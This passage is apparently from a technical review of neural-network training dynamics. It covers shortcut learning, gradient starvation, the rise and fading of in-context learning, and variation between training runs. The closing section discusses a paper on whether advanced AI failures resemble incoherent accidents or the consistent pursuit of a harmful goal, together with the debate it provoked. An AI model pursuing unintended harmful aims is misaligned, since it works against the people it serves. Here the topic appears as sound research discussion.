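Theorem 11 depends on random errors, but full-batch gradient descent has none. Li and colleagues suggest that an example switches strategy when the network fails to fit the irrelevant detail in it, and they assume this happens independently and with equal probability for every example. But they also say the network must fit that detail mainly to make up for the shortcut's mistakes, so switches should be more common among examples that use the shortcut. Bergin and Lipman showed that the selected equilibrium can change when error rates differ between states.

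Without random errors, the starting point determines which strategy spreads. If fewer than 55 per cent of the examples use the core strategy when the subnetworks form, the shortcut takes over. Since networks learn colour first, we can predict without analysing long-run behaviour that full-batch training favours the shortcut.

The link to small batches is also loose. The model divides up an effective number of examples, weighted towards those with larger errors, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this does not exactly match real batches. They also assume that w₁ and w₂ hardly change during one pass through the data. But if the weights as a whole hardly change, the small-batch updates add up to nearly the same movement as one larger full-batch step, so batch size should make little difference, whatever the average payoffs within batches.

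The payoffs also change during training. When all the examples use the shortcut, w₂ rises and w₁ rises more slowly. From the values above, they soon reach w₁ = 0.16 and w₂ = 0.5. The threshold for the core strategy is then about 47 per cent, so the shortcut is no longer risk-dominant and Theorem 11 no longer applies. The shortcut's advantage shrinks because the examples that use it have less and less error left to remove.

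Li and colleagues therefore add equations in which the amounts of training and the share of core examples change together. In a simulation starting from w₁ = 0.02 and w₂ = 0.4, the share of core examples quickly approached zero when optimisation noise was weak, but the core strategy gradually took over when that noise was four times as strong. Stronger noise in the data, which makes learning fade sooner in these equations, left the shortcut ahead. For fixed payoffs, optimisation noise pulls the average share of core examples towards one half, so it helps whichever strategy is behind rather than the core strategy specifically.

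### Gradient starvation

Shortcut learning can also be explained without treating features as players. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases in which a network learns a common feature first and then learns rarer ones more slowly. Once the network can use the common feature to get an example right, the loss on that example is small, and so is the gradient for learning its other features.

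Suppose colour alone gives its usual label a score of 5 in a two-class problem with the standard classification loss. Before training, each example pushes on the weights with a strength of 0.5. Once the network has learned to use colour, the strength is 0.007 for an example whose colour agrees with its label and 0.993 for a conflicting one. If 10 per cent of the examples conflict, the average push towards learning the digit's shape falls from 0.5 to about 0.105. The network then learns shape at about a fifth of the original rate, and stops only if it memorises the conflicting examples, which removes their push too. Any two circuits that share a loss can compete as substitutes in this way.

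In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) define one feature as starving another if making the first stronger in the data lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified network with two coupled features of unequal strength. They also derive a remedy, spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's output scores. The penalty stops the network from becoming very confident from one feature alone, so a useful error signal remains for the others.

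The researchers tested spectral decoupling on a harder version of Colored-MNIST, in which a quarter of the labels are wrong and the link between colour and label reverses in the test images. Accuracy on those images was 23.7 per cent with ordinary training, 68.4 per cent with spectral decoupling, and 73.0 per cent for a network trained on grey images. They used the test images to choose the settings, so the result shows what the method can achieve but isn't a reliable guide to how well it would work on a new problem.

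With the digits removed and only the colours left, the ordinary network and the decoupled one both scored 9.4 per cent, so both had learned the colour rule. The decoupled network had also learned the shapes and was less confident about colour. The core feature prevailed without the shortcut disappearing, whereas in the game's long-run states every example uses the same strategy.

### Learning rate, conflicting examples and what the game adds

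Gradient starvation alone does not explain why batch size should matter. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that large learning rates reduced reliance on shortcuts across many datasets and network types. Varying other settings instead, including batch size, worked no better and often worse. On their version of Colored-MNIST, the learning rate changed test accuracy by about 31 percentage points in a large image network but by only about 4 in a fully connected one, the type that Li and colleagues used.

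Their explanation relies on conflicting examples, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. With a large learning rate, the output scores grow quickly while the network still follows the shortcut, so it becomes confidently wrong on these examples. If 2.5 per cent of the examples conflict and the shortcut's answer leads by a score of 1, the conflicting examples account for about 10 per cent of the total loss. If all the scores grow fivefold, they account for about 95 per cent, and the next updates mainly correct the shortcut's mistakes. In their experiments, the higher this share peaked, the better the network did on test images where the shortcut no longer helped.

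Barsbey and colleagues also followed individual neurons in an image network. With a large learning rate, most neurons that responded more to the core feature than to the shortcut after about ten steps continued to do so until the end of training, while those that responded more to the shortcut often changed. This resembles selection between two populations, but the pressure comes from the network's errors, not from the chance grouping of examples.

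Small batches may even encourage some shortcuts. *Watch Out Your Album!* (2025) added private content, unrelated to the task, to some of the training data for models that handle both images and text. The added content changed the gradients more when batches were smaller. On one set of images, the similarity between gradients with and without it was 92.0 per cent for single examples and 96.7 per cent for batches of eight. The paper's explanation is that a small batch can contain chance correlations that are absent from the full dataset. Colour in Colored-MNIST differs because it is correlated with the label throughout the training set.

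The game does add a testable claim about interference. If γ measures something real, reducing the overlap between the core and shortcut subnetworks should make the core feature easier to select, even with the same data and noise. Li and colleagues point to existing methods that separate features in this way, but did not measure or vary γ in a trained network.

Varying the proportion of conflicting examples could distinguish the two kinds of explanation, because neither the payoff table nor the conditions of Theorem 12 include it. If the game is right, small batches should favour the core feature whether colour agrees with the label in 90 per cent of the images or in 99.9 per cent. If errors on conflicting examples drive the change, the advantage of small batches should fade as those examples become rarer. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that when conflicting examples are rare enough, the shortcut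 dominates and the network gets almost all of them wrong, even with as much data as it would need to learn the core feature alone. Their proof requires large batches, which have little gradient noise, so it does not cover small batches.

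## Rivals that share parts: learning from context and learning in the weights

The game between shortcut and core features assumes that each strategy has its own subnetwork. In transformers, two strategies can use the same components, so training one also trains part of the other.

### Two ways to answer a prompt

Suppose a prompt shows a handwritten character labelled 24, another labelled 25, and then a new drawing of the first character. A transformer can find the matching drawing earlier in the prompt and copy its label, which researchers call in-context learning. If that character had the label 24 throughout training, the transformer could instead have stored the link in its weights, which is in-weights learning. Both methods give 24 here, but only in-context learning works when a prompt gives characters new labels.

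The usual circuit for in-context learning is an induction head, which uses two attention layers. The first layer copies information about each drawing to the label that follows it. The second layer compares the final drawing with the information stored at each label, then copies the label that matches.

In-context learning often appears early in training and later fades, even though the training prompts still allow it. Researchers reported this in 2023, and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found it again on handwritten characters, in results averaged over four runs. It is puzzling that a useful ability disappears, and that it appears at all if training eventually favours something else.

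### One second layer for two strategies

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each. The training data had 20 drawings of each of 12,800 characters. Every prompt contained labelled drawings of two characters, one of each, followed by an unlabelled drawing of one of those two. Each character kept its label throughout training.

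To find out which strategy the network was using, they swapped the two labels in the prompt. A network that copies from the prompt then gives the swapped label, and one that relies on memory gives the label from training. Early on, the network mostly followed the prompt. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and by the end the network gave the labels from training.

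In the final strategy, the network used stored knowledge to decide which label in the prompt was right, then copied that label. When the correct label was missing from the prompt, accuracy was only 0.08 per cent even after a much longer run, compared with 0.008 per cent for guessing. When the prompt contained the correct label but attached it to the wrong drawing, the network chose it over the other label 98.7 per cent of the time.

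This hybrid strategy uses the same second layer as in-context learning. When Singh and colleagues put the final second layer into earlier copies of the network, those copies behaved almost as before, except at the very start of training. When they put the first layer from one point in training into later copies, those copies behaved as the network had at that point. The switch therefore happens in the first layer, where the heads shift their attention from the previous item to their own position.

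The shared layer also explains why in-context learning appears. On prompts with freshly shuffled labels, which only in-context learning can solve, a new network learned very slowly. It learned quickly once the researchers gave it the second layer from the end of an ordinary training run. That layer might have kept traces of earlier in-context learning, so they repeated the test with second layers from a network trained on prompts that only the hybrid strategy could solve. Layers saved between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training still helped, but earlier and later ones did not.

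The hybrid strategy can develop without in-context learning. When Singh and colleagues prevented the first layer from attending to the previous item, in-context learning never appeared, but the hybrid strategy developed at nearly the usual pace.

### Cooperation and competition in one loss

Singh and colleagues summarise these results in a small mathematical model. With single numbers in place of their lists of numbers, its loss is

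L = ((1 − abc)² + μ) × (1 − dbc)² + αa²d²

The variables b and c represent the shared second layer, while a and d represent the two uses of the first layer. The in-context strategy is complete when abc = 1, and the hybrid strategy is complete when dbc = 1. μ is the error that remains when the in-context strategy is complete, and α sets the penalty for using the first layer in both ways. In the full model, d is a longer list than a, which makes it slower to learn. In simulations with μ and α both at 0.1, in-context learning usually formed first and then disappeared.

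While all four numbers are small, gradient descent increases b at the rate

2c(a + 1.1d)

If only the in-context strategy were available, the rate would be 2ac. With both strategies available, the shared part therefore grows about twice as fast when a and d are equal. The speedup matters because a strategy that depends on three numbers together starts slowly, like the earlier chain of three weights.

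The conflict comes later. If in-context learning is complete and d is zero, the loss is 0.1, and increasing d slightly reduces it. As d grows, the penalty pushes a down, until both a and the loss reach zero. So in-context learning is not an equilibrium for any μ above zero, though the network may spend a long time near it. If μ is zero, either strategy alone gives zero loss and can be the end state, so the network normally ends up with the faster one.

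To apply the idea to real networks, Singh and colleagues made copying from the prompt easier by making the matching drawing identical to the final one, and in-context learning then persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a larger, 12-layer transformer, although that network had not completely lost it without the change either.

Because both strategies use the second layer, treating the components as players makes more sense than treating the strategies as rival players. Each strategy is then a combination of the components' choices. The first layer has two options, and the second layer's choice works with either. All the components share one loss, so the conflict is over how to use the first layer.

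### When the strategies share less, or share something else

Memory can also block in-context learning from the start. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to complete pairs of symbols that had appeared earlier in the prompt. Some symbols were too rare to memorise, but each common symbol usually appeared with the same partner. A two-layer network memorised these usual partners first, through a direct route from input to output that the induction head did not need.

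Once that memory is strong, gradient starvation sets in. Musat and colleagues prove that the gradient for in-context learning shrinks to approximately the fraction

r + (1 − r)v

where r is the share of prompts that ask about a rare symbol and v is the share of common symbols that appear with an unusual partner. If both are 10 per cent, in-context learning receives 19 per cent of its original gradient. Unlike in the character task, no shared layer helps in-context learning to form. Repeating the relevant pair in the prompt has the opposite effect. In long prompts, two copies roughly double the gradient for in-context learning.

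Circuits can also affect each other indirectly, so a circuit's own starting strength is not enough to predict whether it wins. In a network with three attention layers, an induction head can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues varied two starting weights and recorded which version won. The 1–2 and 1–3 versions share a component because both use layer 1 for the first step, and the boundary between the starting weights that favored each was gradual. Their boundaries with the 2–3 version were sharp. The 1–2 version seemed to need a large starting value for a weight that belonged to the 2–3 version. The researchers suggest that this weight strengthened the 2–3 version, which held back the 1–3 version.

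In a different task, the strategies share the other layer. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities. The training sequences were 512 states long and came from between 4 and 2,048 chains. The researchers then tested the transformers on both the training chains and new ones.

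Park and colleagues compared the networks' predictions with four algorithms. Two predict directly from counts in the prompt. The other two use the counts to identify which training chain the prompt came from, then recall that chain's table. In each case, one algorithm counts single states and the other counts pairs of neighbouring states. Counting pairs and predicting directly works best on new chains, but recalling the table gives a lower training loss. With 128 chains, error on new chains dropped sharply after about 600 steps and later rose again, while error on the training chains stayed low.

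A weighted blend of the four algorithms matched the networks' predictions almost perfectly, but this does not show that the networks contain four separate circuits. Blend weights fitted only on the training chains also predicted how error on new chains would change. The order in which the algorithms took over varied with the set-up, and a network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before direct prediction from pairs appeared.

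In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined the internals of networks trained on the same task. In both algorithms that use pairs, the first layer attends to the preceding state. One algorithm then uses the second layer to find earlier occurrences of the current state, while the other uses it to gather information from the whole sequence and identify the chain. The strategies therefore share the first layer and conflict over the second, the reverse of what happens in the character task.

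Gibson and colleagues also found two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the lower one, the network memorises too quickly for the algorithm that generalises better to appear. Between the two, that algorithm appears and then fades after a delay that grows roughly as the inverse square of the distance to the upper threshold, so halving the distance makes it last about four times as long. They propose that above the upper threshold the network cannot store the chains reliably, so it keeps generalising indefinitely.

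### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Another explanation does not depend on which parts the strategies use. A general method may be simpler than a memorising one but slightly less accurate on the training data, and training may favour simplicity early and accuracy later.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, tested this idea with prompts of up to 16 examples. Each example paired eight numbers with their weighted sum, plus some noise. The eight coefficients in that sum were hidden, and each set of coefficients counts as one task. The general method, ridge regression, estimates the coefficients from the examples alone. The memorising method averages the sets of coefficients seen in training, giving more weight to those that fit the examples well.

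They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on between 1 and 32,768 tasks, and on an unlimited supply of tasks. With up to 128 tasks, the finished networks behaved like the memorising method. With 362 or more, they behaved like ridge regression, and with 182 or 256 they fell between the two. With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks first approached ridge regression during training and then moved away from it.

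The free-energy formula predicts this kind of switch. In the earlier calculation, the preference switched at about 4,200 examples. If more tasks halved the difference in loss and doubled the difference in the local learning coefficient λ, the switch would come at about 20,000.

Carroll and colleagues found that the gap in loss between the two methods does shrink as the number of tasks rises. The estimated λ of the memorising networks rose with the number of tasks and passed that of the ridge networks around where the temporary phase began. But the estimate stopped rising above 32 tasks, perhaps because the networks only approximated the memorising method. The formula describes Bayesian inference rather than gradient descent, and in this form it does not cover grokking, where complexity falls.

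Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the trade-off into numerical predictions for three tasks: estimating the contents of an urn, linear regression and classification. They treat a network's output as a blend of the memorising and general methods. After N training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

γNʳG − C

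G is the memorising method's advantage in training loss, and C reflects how much more complex it is than the other method. They estimated complexity by compressing each method's code and data with ordinary file compressors. They set γ, r and an exponent in C by fitting the formula to 11 training runs. Since r is below 1, evidence for memorising accumulates more and more slowly. If r were one half, doubling C/G would quadruple the number of steps before the switch.

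The formula predicted outputs accurately in all three tasks, including under conditions not used to fit it. For linear regression, it explained 97 per cent of the variation on average. As predicted, the time before the switch grew faster than the number of tasks, although the last two observed switches came later than the formula implied. Wider networks memorised more and had a smaller fitted complexity penalty. The formula's success is strong evidence about how the networks behave, but many internal mechanisms could produce the same blend.

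### Telling the explanations apart

The two explanations overlap, because the model of Singh and colleagues also needs a difference in loss for in-context learning to fade. They differ on what else matters. A shared second layer explains why in-context learning would form faster when the hybrid strategy is also available, but a trade-off between two finished solutions does not.

But the same pattern can occur without competing circuits. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) studied models that learn only how much weight to give each of a fixed set of features. These models cannot build new circuits, but they still generalised to new regression tasks before memorising the training tasks. With squared error, their loss is bowl-shaped, so the generalising phase cannot be a separate equilibrium.

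Turnbull and Simon show that the generalising solution is approximately the simple part of the memorising solution. The model first learns the average task, then a term that estimates the current task from the prompt, and finally more complicated terms that depend on the details of the training tasks. In this case, the model passes through the generalising solution on its way to the memorising one.

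They then tested the idea in 12-layer transformers with 256 regression tasks. When they adjusted the tasks to remove kurtosis, a measure of one way a set of values departs from a bell curve, the networks kept generalising throughout the run. When they kept 30 per cent of the usual kurtosis, the networks began memorising later than normal. The number of tasks was the same each time, so a measure of complexity that only counts stored tasks cannot explain the difference, though a more detailed version of the trade-off might.

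A direct test would give the character network extra first-layer heads that can only attend to the previous item, and leave the data unchanged. If conflict over the first layer causes in-context learning to fade, the hybrid strategy should form sooner and the ability to use new labels should survive, as happens in the small model when α is set to zero. If only loss and complexity matter, and the extra heads change neither by much, the switch should happen at about the usual time. Testing with both new and swapped labels would show whether the network had lost the in-context circuit or just stopped using it.

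### The end state or only the route

In the character task, changing the order of training affected whether in-context learning appeared along the way, but not which strategy the network ended up using. Singh and colleagues first trained a network on prompts that only the hybrid strategy could solve, then switched to ordinary prompts. In-context learning still appeared and faded if the first stage was short, but never appeared if it was long. The network ended up using the hybrid strategy in both cases, and also when the researchers blocked in-context learning altogether. Different random starting weights changed the timing but not the outcome.

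This is evidence against two equilibria for that combination of network and data. But when the network had added feed-forward layers and the data had only five drawings per character, in-context learning faded and later returned, which makes any claim about a final state uncertain.

Changing the data can alter the end state, as the identical drawings did, but this changes the game, as does changing the strength of attention in modular addition. The effect of increasing the number of tasks is harder to interpret. For any finite number of tasks, the memorising method still has a slightly lower training loss, so a network that keeps generalising must lack the capacity, the training time or a usable path to reach it. Carroll and colleagues could not determine which. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks trained on many tasks were still drifting slowly towards memorising, while Gibson and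 colleagues propose a real limit on storage.

The three versions of the induction head are better evidence for several equilibria, because the data were the same and the starting weights determined which version won. But these versions all do the same job, as do the different frequencies in modular addition. A useful experiment on strategies that behave differently on new inputs would be to train a network on identical drawings until in-context learning is stable, then switch to ordinary drawings. The small model predicts that in-context learning would fade. If it survived a very long run, the order of training would have changed the strategy the network ended with, as well as how it got there.

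## What the game picture predicts about coherence and predictability

Circuits that share a loss all have the same payoff. This gives the game a potential, so training with small steps behaves as if it maximised a single function. It doesn't follow that the trained network behaves like an agent with a single goal, applying one rule or working towards one outcome in every situation.

### One loss is not one goal

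The potential ranks sets of weights, while a goal ranks outcomes. The two rankings need not match, because the error part of the loss depends only on the network's outputs for the training inputs. Networks that give the same outputs on those inputs have the same error, however much their outputs differ on other inputs.

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "The dog will chase the cat that can swim" into "Will the dog chase the cat that can swim?" A network can do this by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, as English grammar requires, or by using a word-order rule that moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Both rules gave the right answer for every question in the training data. They give different results for "The dog that can swim will bark", which the word-order rule turns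 into "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

Suppose two rules disagree on ten kinds of sentence, and a network uses only one rule within each kind. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign the rules, all with the same error on the training questions, and only two of them use the same rule for all ten kinds.

Training favours some of these equilibria over others. Weight decay penalises large weights regardless of the network's outputs, and a network with one mechanism for all sentences may need smaller weights than one that switches between two. This could favour consistency, but it would also favour whichever rule needs smaller weights, even if that rule is wrong.

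Every network Qin and colleagues trained was perfect on new sentences where the grammatical rule and the word-order rule agreed. Where the rules disagreed, some networks always followed the grammatical rule, some always followed the word-order rule, and others mixed the two. A network that always follows the word-order rule is as consistent as one that always follows the grammatical rule, so consistency does not show that a network learned what its designers intended.

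### Four predictions

The game picture makes predictions about consistency, and the simplest case is two circuits whose outputs are added together. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question one circuit contributes +3 in favour of "yes" and the other contributes −2. The total is 1, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, for "yes". If the first circuit becomes 25 per cent weaker and the second 25 per cent stronger, the total is 2.25 − 2.5 = −0.25. The probability of "yes" falls to 0.44, so the most likely answer changes to "no", as it would for any such shift above 20 per cent.

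If the circuits had contributed +3 and +2, the same shift would have moved the probability only from 0.993 to 0.991. Changes in the relative strength of a network's circuits should therefore have little effect on its behaviour unless the circuits disagree.

The other predictions require several stable equilibria. The table compares all four predictions with what follows from assuming only that the loss has several minima, without any circuits or players.

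| Prediction | Why the game implies it | Do several minima alone imply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour is stable where circuits agree and depends on their relative strength where they disagree | The outputs add up | They imply differences between runs on unfamiliar inputs, but not the role of strength |
| Runs from different random starts fall into clusters | Mixtures of rival circuits are unstable | Yes, if the minima differ in behaviour |
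| The end state depends on the network's history | Each equilibrium has its own basin of attraction | Yes |
| Noise and batch size shift the odds in a known direction | Some equilibria are easier to leave than others | They imply that noise may matter, but not the direction |

Even within the game between a memorising and a generalising circuit, the prediction of clusters holds only when κ is above 2, because below 2 every run ends at the same mixture.

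### Stable on familiar inputs, variable on others

The pattern was well known before anyone connected it with games. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of Google's language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small added classifier and in the order of the training examples. On new examples of the same kind as the training examples, their accuracy ranged only from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent.

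They then tested the copies on sentence pairs designed to expose any that followed a crude rule of answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. Under that rule, "the doctor visited the lawyer" would wrongly imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs that swapped subject and object in this way, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

Copies scored between 93 and 98 per cent on sentences where the crude rule gave the right answer, and between 5 and 55 per cent where it gave the wrong one, which fits the first prediction well. But disagreement between rules did not always produce so much variation. On sentences that exposed a related rule, under which a sentence implies any unbroken stretch of its own words, every copy scored between 1 and 14 per cent. The game picture can explain this if the crude rule was much stronger than its competitor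 in all 100 copies, but without a measurement of strength, that explanation could fit almost any result.

Qin and colleagues observed the same contrast within single training runs. They trained 50 networks on each of several datasets and tested them every 2,000 steps. Accuracy was stable on sentences where the rules agreed, but in some runs it swung up and down on the other sentences until training ended.

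Two nearly balanced circuits could produce such swings, since a small change in either would flip many answers, but lasting swings would need gradient noise or large steps. If both circuits give the same outputs on the training questions, those questions alone cannot favour either circuit. But half of the data was statements for the network to copy, and the type of statement strongly affected which rule the network used for questions. Random variation in the statements from batch to batch might therefore favour first one circuit and then the other. Nobody has tested this, and a single mechanism whose behaviour on unfamiliar sentences drifts would produce the same swings.

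The variety of the copied statements also mattered. When their grammatical structures came from fewer than five patterns, training was stable, but the networks memorised the structures they had seen and applied the grammatical rule only to those. With at least 50 patterns, they reliably settled on the grammatical rule. Training was unstable between about 5 and 20 patterns, where the statements were too varied to memorise but not varied enough to teach a general rule. In game terms, memorisation was a third strategy, and behaviour was least predictable where no strategy had a clear advantage.

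Testing the role of strength would require looking inside the networks. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) looked inside many models that had learned either question formation or a bracket-matching task. Certain attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which models would follow the hierarchical rule on unfamiliar ones, which is encouraging for forecasting behaviour. However, causal tests suggested that some of these patterns suppressed the behaviour they predicted. These patterns reliably indicated which rule would win but were not the circuit that implemented it, so they should not be treated as direct measures of a circuit's strength.

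### Clusters of training runs

The scores of the 100 BERT copies were widely scattered, but later work found groups among them. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) examined the loss along straight lines between the weights of trained text classifiers. The loss did not rise between classifiers in the same cluster, but high barriers of loss separated different clusters. On the sentence-implication task, one cluster behaved as if it ignored word order, and another used rules based on syntax. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), sorting the 100 copies by these barriers gives essentially the same two groups as sorting them by their scores on the misleading sentences.

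In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used many more runs to look for clusters. They trained 200 networks of each size on adding numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The share of successes rose gradually with size, although the most common result jumped.

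Scoring answers as right or wrong can create artificial groups, so they also measured the loss, which varies continuously, and the groups remained. By contrast, when they retrained parts of a language model 80 times, the losses on general text formed a single smooth cluster, while the losses on multiple-choice questions formed more than one. Networks with similar overall loss can therefore differ greatly in what they have learned.

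Not all of these groups reflect a choice between competing abilities. In the multiple-choice experiment, the failing models scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the required format, which looks more like a missing ability than a competing one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that abilities compete for limited capacity in small models, but they measured behaviour and did not isolate the competing circuits.

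Question formation is a better case because each group follows a different rule. When 90 per cent of the copied statements favoured the grammatical rule, most six-layer networks scored 100 per cent and some scored 0, while three-layer networks formed a single group around 70 per cent. The six-layer result resembles a game in which one circuit excludes the other, and the three-layer result resembles one in which they coexist. κ also rises with depth, but even a three-layer transformer has many more than two successive sets of weights, so κ alone should not produce the change. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the smaller networks' lack of capacity.

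The split was also less clean in the earlier experiments of Qin and colleagues, whose runs formed two clear groups, at 0 and 100 per cent, only after they excluded the unstable ones. Networks in less stable runs applied either rule less consistently. Qin and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps, compared with 600,000 for Zhao and colleagues, so some of the unstable runs may have needed longer to settle.

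Timing is a more general problem. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten random starts at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training. In one task, a model saw a string of numbers, then the beginning of the same string again, and had to continue it. The ability appeared abruptly, at a different time in each run, and some small models never acquired it. All ten models acquired it at each of the two largest sizes, 160 and 410 million weights, and larger models acquired it earlier on average.

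Random delays can sort runs into clusters even when there is only one equilibrium. Suppose every run that hasn't yet made the jump has the same chance of making it at each step, and half of all runs make it within 100,000 steps. By step 143,000, when Pythia's training stopped, about 63 per cent would have made it. The results would then fall into two groups, although all the runs would eventually reach the same state.

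Baherwani and colleagues also found a plausible reason for the delays. They took a model from just before the jump and gave 16 of its attention heads their attention patterns from just after it. This recovered most of the improvement, so much of what the ability needed was already in place. Several heads had to learn complementary patterns, including one for looking at the previous item and one for copying. These heads depend on one another, like the three weights in the chain, but the result can be explained without a rival circuit.

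### Whether history matters

If two equilibria are stable on the same data, a network's earlier training can determine which one it reaches. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) provides a small test. Pretrained image models learned to judge whether two objects in a picture were the same. The runs started from identical weights and differed only in the order of the training examples. In each of the two set-ups that generalised best, most of the five runs did well on three unfamiliar sets of images, but one or two did much worse on all three.

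The order of the examples evidently mattered, but the experiment does not show whether it changed the final state or only the speed of learning. Five runs per set-up are also too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs. The BERT copies show a similar dependence on example order and classifier weights, and it is equally unclear whether these affected the final state or only the speed. McCoy and colleagues attributed their results to many local minima, with nothing in the network favoring one over another. This explanation does not require competition between circuits.

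The stable runs on question formation are stronger evidence, because networks trained on the same mixture of data kept opposite rules until training ended. But Qin and colleagues note earlier work in which transformers switched from the word-order rule to the grammatical rule long after mastering the training task, so a network that scores zero may still switch with more training. In other systems, the strategy depends little on earlier training. Grokked networks return to memorising when most of their data is removed, and in the character-labelling task, changing the order of training did not change the final strategy.

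A stricter test would train one group of networks on varied statements that favour the grammatical rule until they follow it reliably, then switch them to data that normally produce the word-order rule. A second group would train on that second dataset from the start. If the groups still followed different rules after a very long run, the earlier training would have determined the final rule, whereas if they converged, it would have affected only how the first group got there.

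### Noise and the odds of each outcome

The seed studies show that training conditions change the odds. None of the 50 networks trained by Qin and colleagues learned the grammatical rule without copied statements like "The dog that can swim will bark", but most did when all the copied statements were of that kind. In the multiple-choice experiment of Zhao and colleagues, nearly all runs failed when 5 per cent of the training data was multiple-choice, and the runs split into two groups at 10 per cent. Above 20 per cent, every run scored around or above chance.

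In game terms, these changes alter the payoffs. Testing the prediction about noise requires comparing batch sizes on fixed data, and neither study reports such a comparison. The batch-size theorems for shortcuts predict the direction of the effect, but they rest on assumptions that real training does not meet. Theories based on flat minima also predict a direction, but only once someone has measured which rule occupies the flatter region. If the word-order rule does, more noise should make the grammatical rule less common.

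A standard statistical test of this would need about 93 runs at each batch size to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 70 per cent in the share of networks that follow one rule. Detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent would take nearly 400. Researchers would also have to match the amount of training across batch sizes and compare runs that had settled, because a smaller batch can change how quickly a network learns a rule as well as which rule it keeps.

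### Incoherent errors in large models

The seed studies compare separately trained networks. A single trained model can also be inconsistent, because it usually draws each word at random from its probabilities. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the errors of large language models come from consistently aiming at the wrong result or from varying between attempts. They split error into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

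error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. If a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly with probability q, and each answer is scored 0 or 1, the average squared error is q, the squared bias is q², and the variance is q(1 − q). Error-incoherence is therefore 1 − q.

Two models can each be wrong 10 per cent of the time on a set of 100 questions but differ in error-incoherence. It is 0 for a model that always gets the same ten questions wrong and 0.9 for a model that has a 10 per cent chance of error on every question.

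Error-incoherence does not track how evenly matched two circuits are. If the circuits' outputs are +3 and −2, the model produces "yes" 73 per cent of the time. Its error-incoherence is 0.73 if "yes" is correct and 0.27 if "no" is correct, although the conflict between the circuits is the same. The measure also does not capture variation between training runs. A network that always uses the word-order rule makes perfectly consistent errors, even if another network trained on the same data always uses the grammatical rule.

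Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all now superseded, on science and knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions. They took at least 30 samples per question in most tests. Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Longer attempts at the same question also had higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although their accuracy was similar.

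In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged.

In a side experiment relevant to competing circuits, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers to imitate the steps of an optimiser moving towards the bottom of a bowl-shaped function. All the training examples served one objective. As the transformers grew, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Incoherent errors can therefore arise without training towards rival goals, for example when small mistakes accumulate over many steps. The team did not investigate the mechanism.

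Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a blog post, objects that the share of a model's error that is random reveals little about its goals. A very capable model could have tiny errors, nearly all random, and still pursue a harmful aim effectively. The post also argues that most of the results show larger models are no less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, a coauthor of the paper, replied that the measure is separate from the overall error rate, and that a model with little bias would at least not pursue the same unintended goal in every attempt. He agreed that incoherence has a complex relationship with model size but called its link with task length extremely robust.

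Both points about the measure are correct. The measure describes how a model misses a target that researchers have specified, but it cannot show what the model is aiming at when it succeeds, or whether the target was a good one. Someone on the research side suggested the narrower name "cross-sample error-consistency" in a comment on the critical post.

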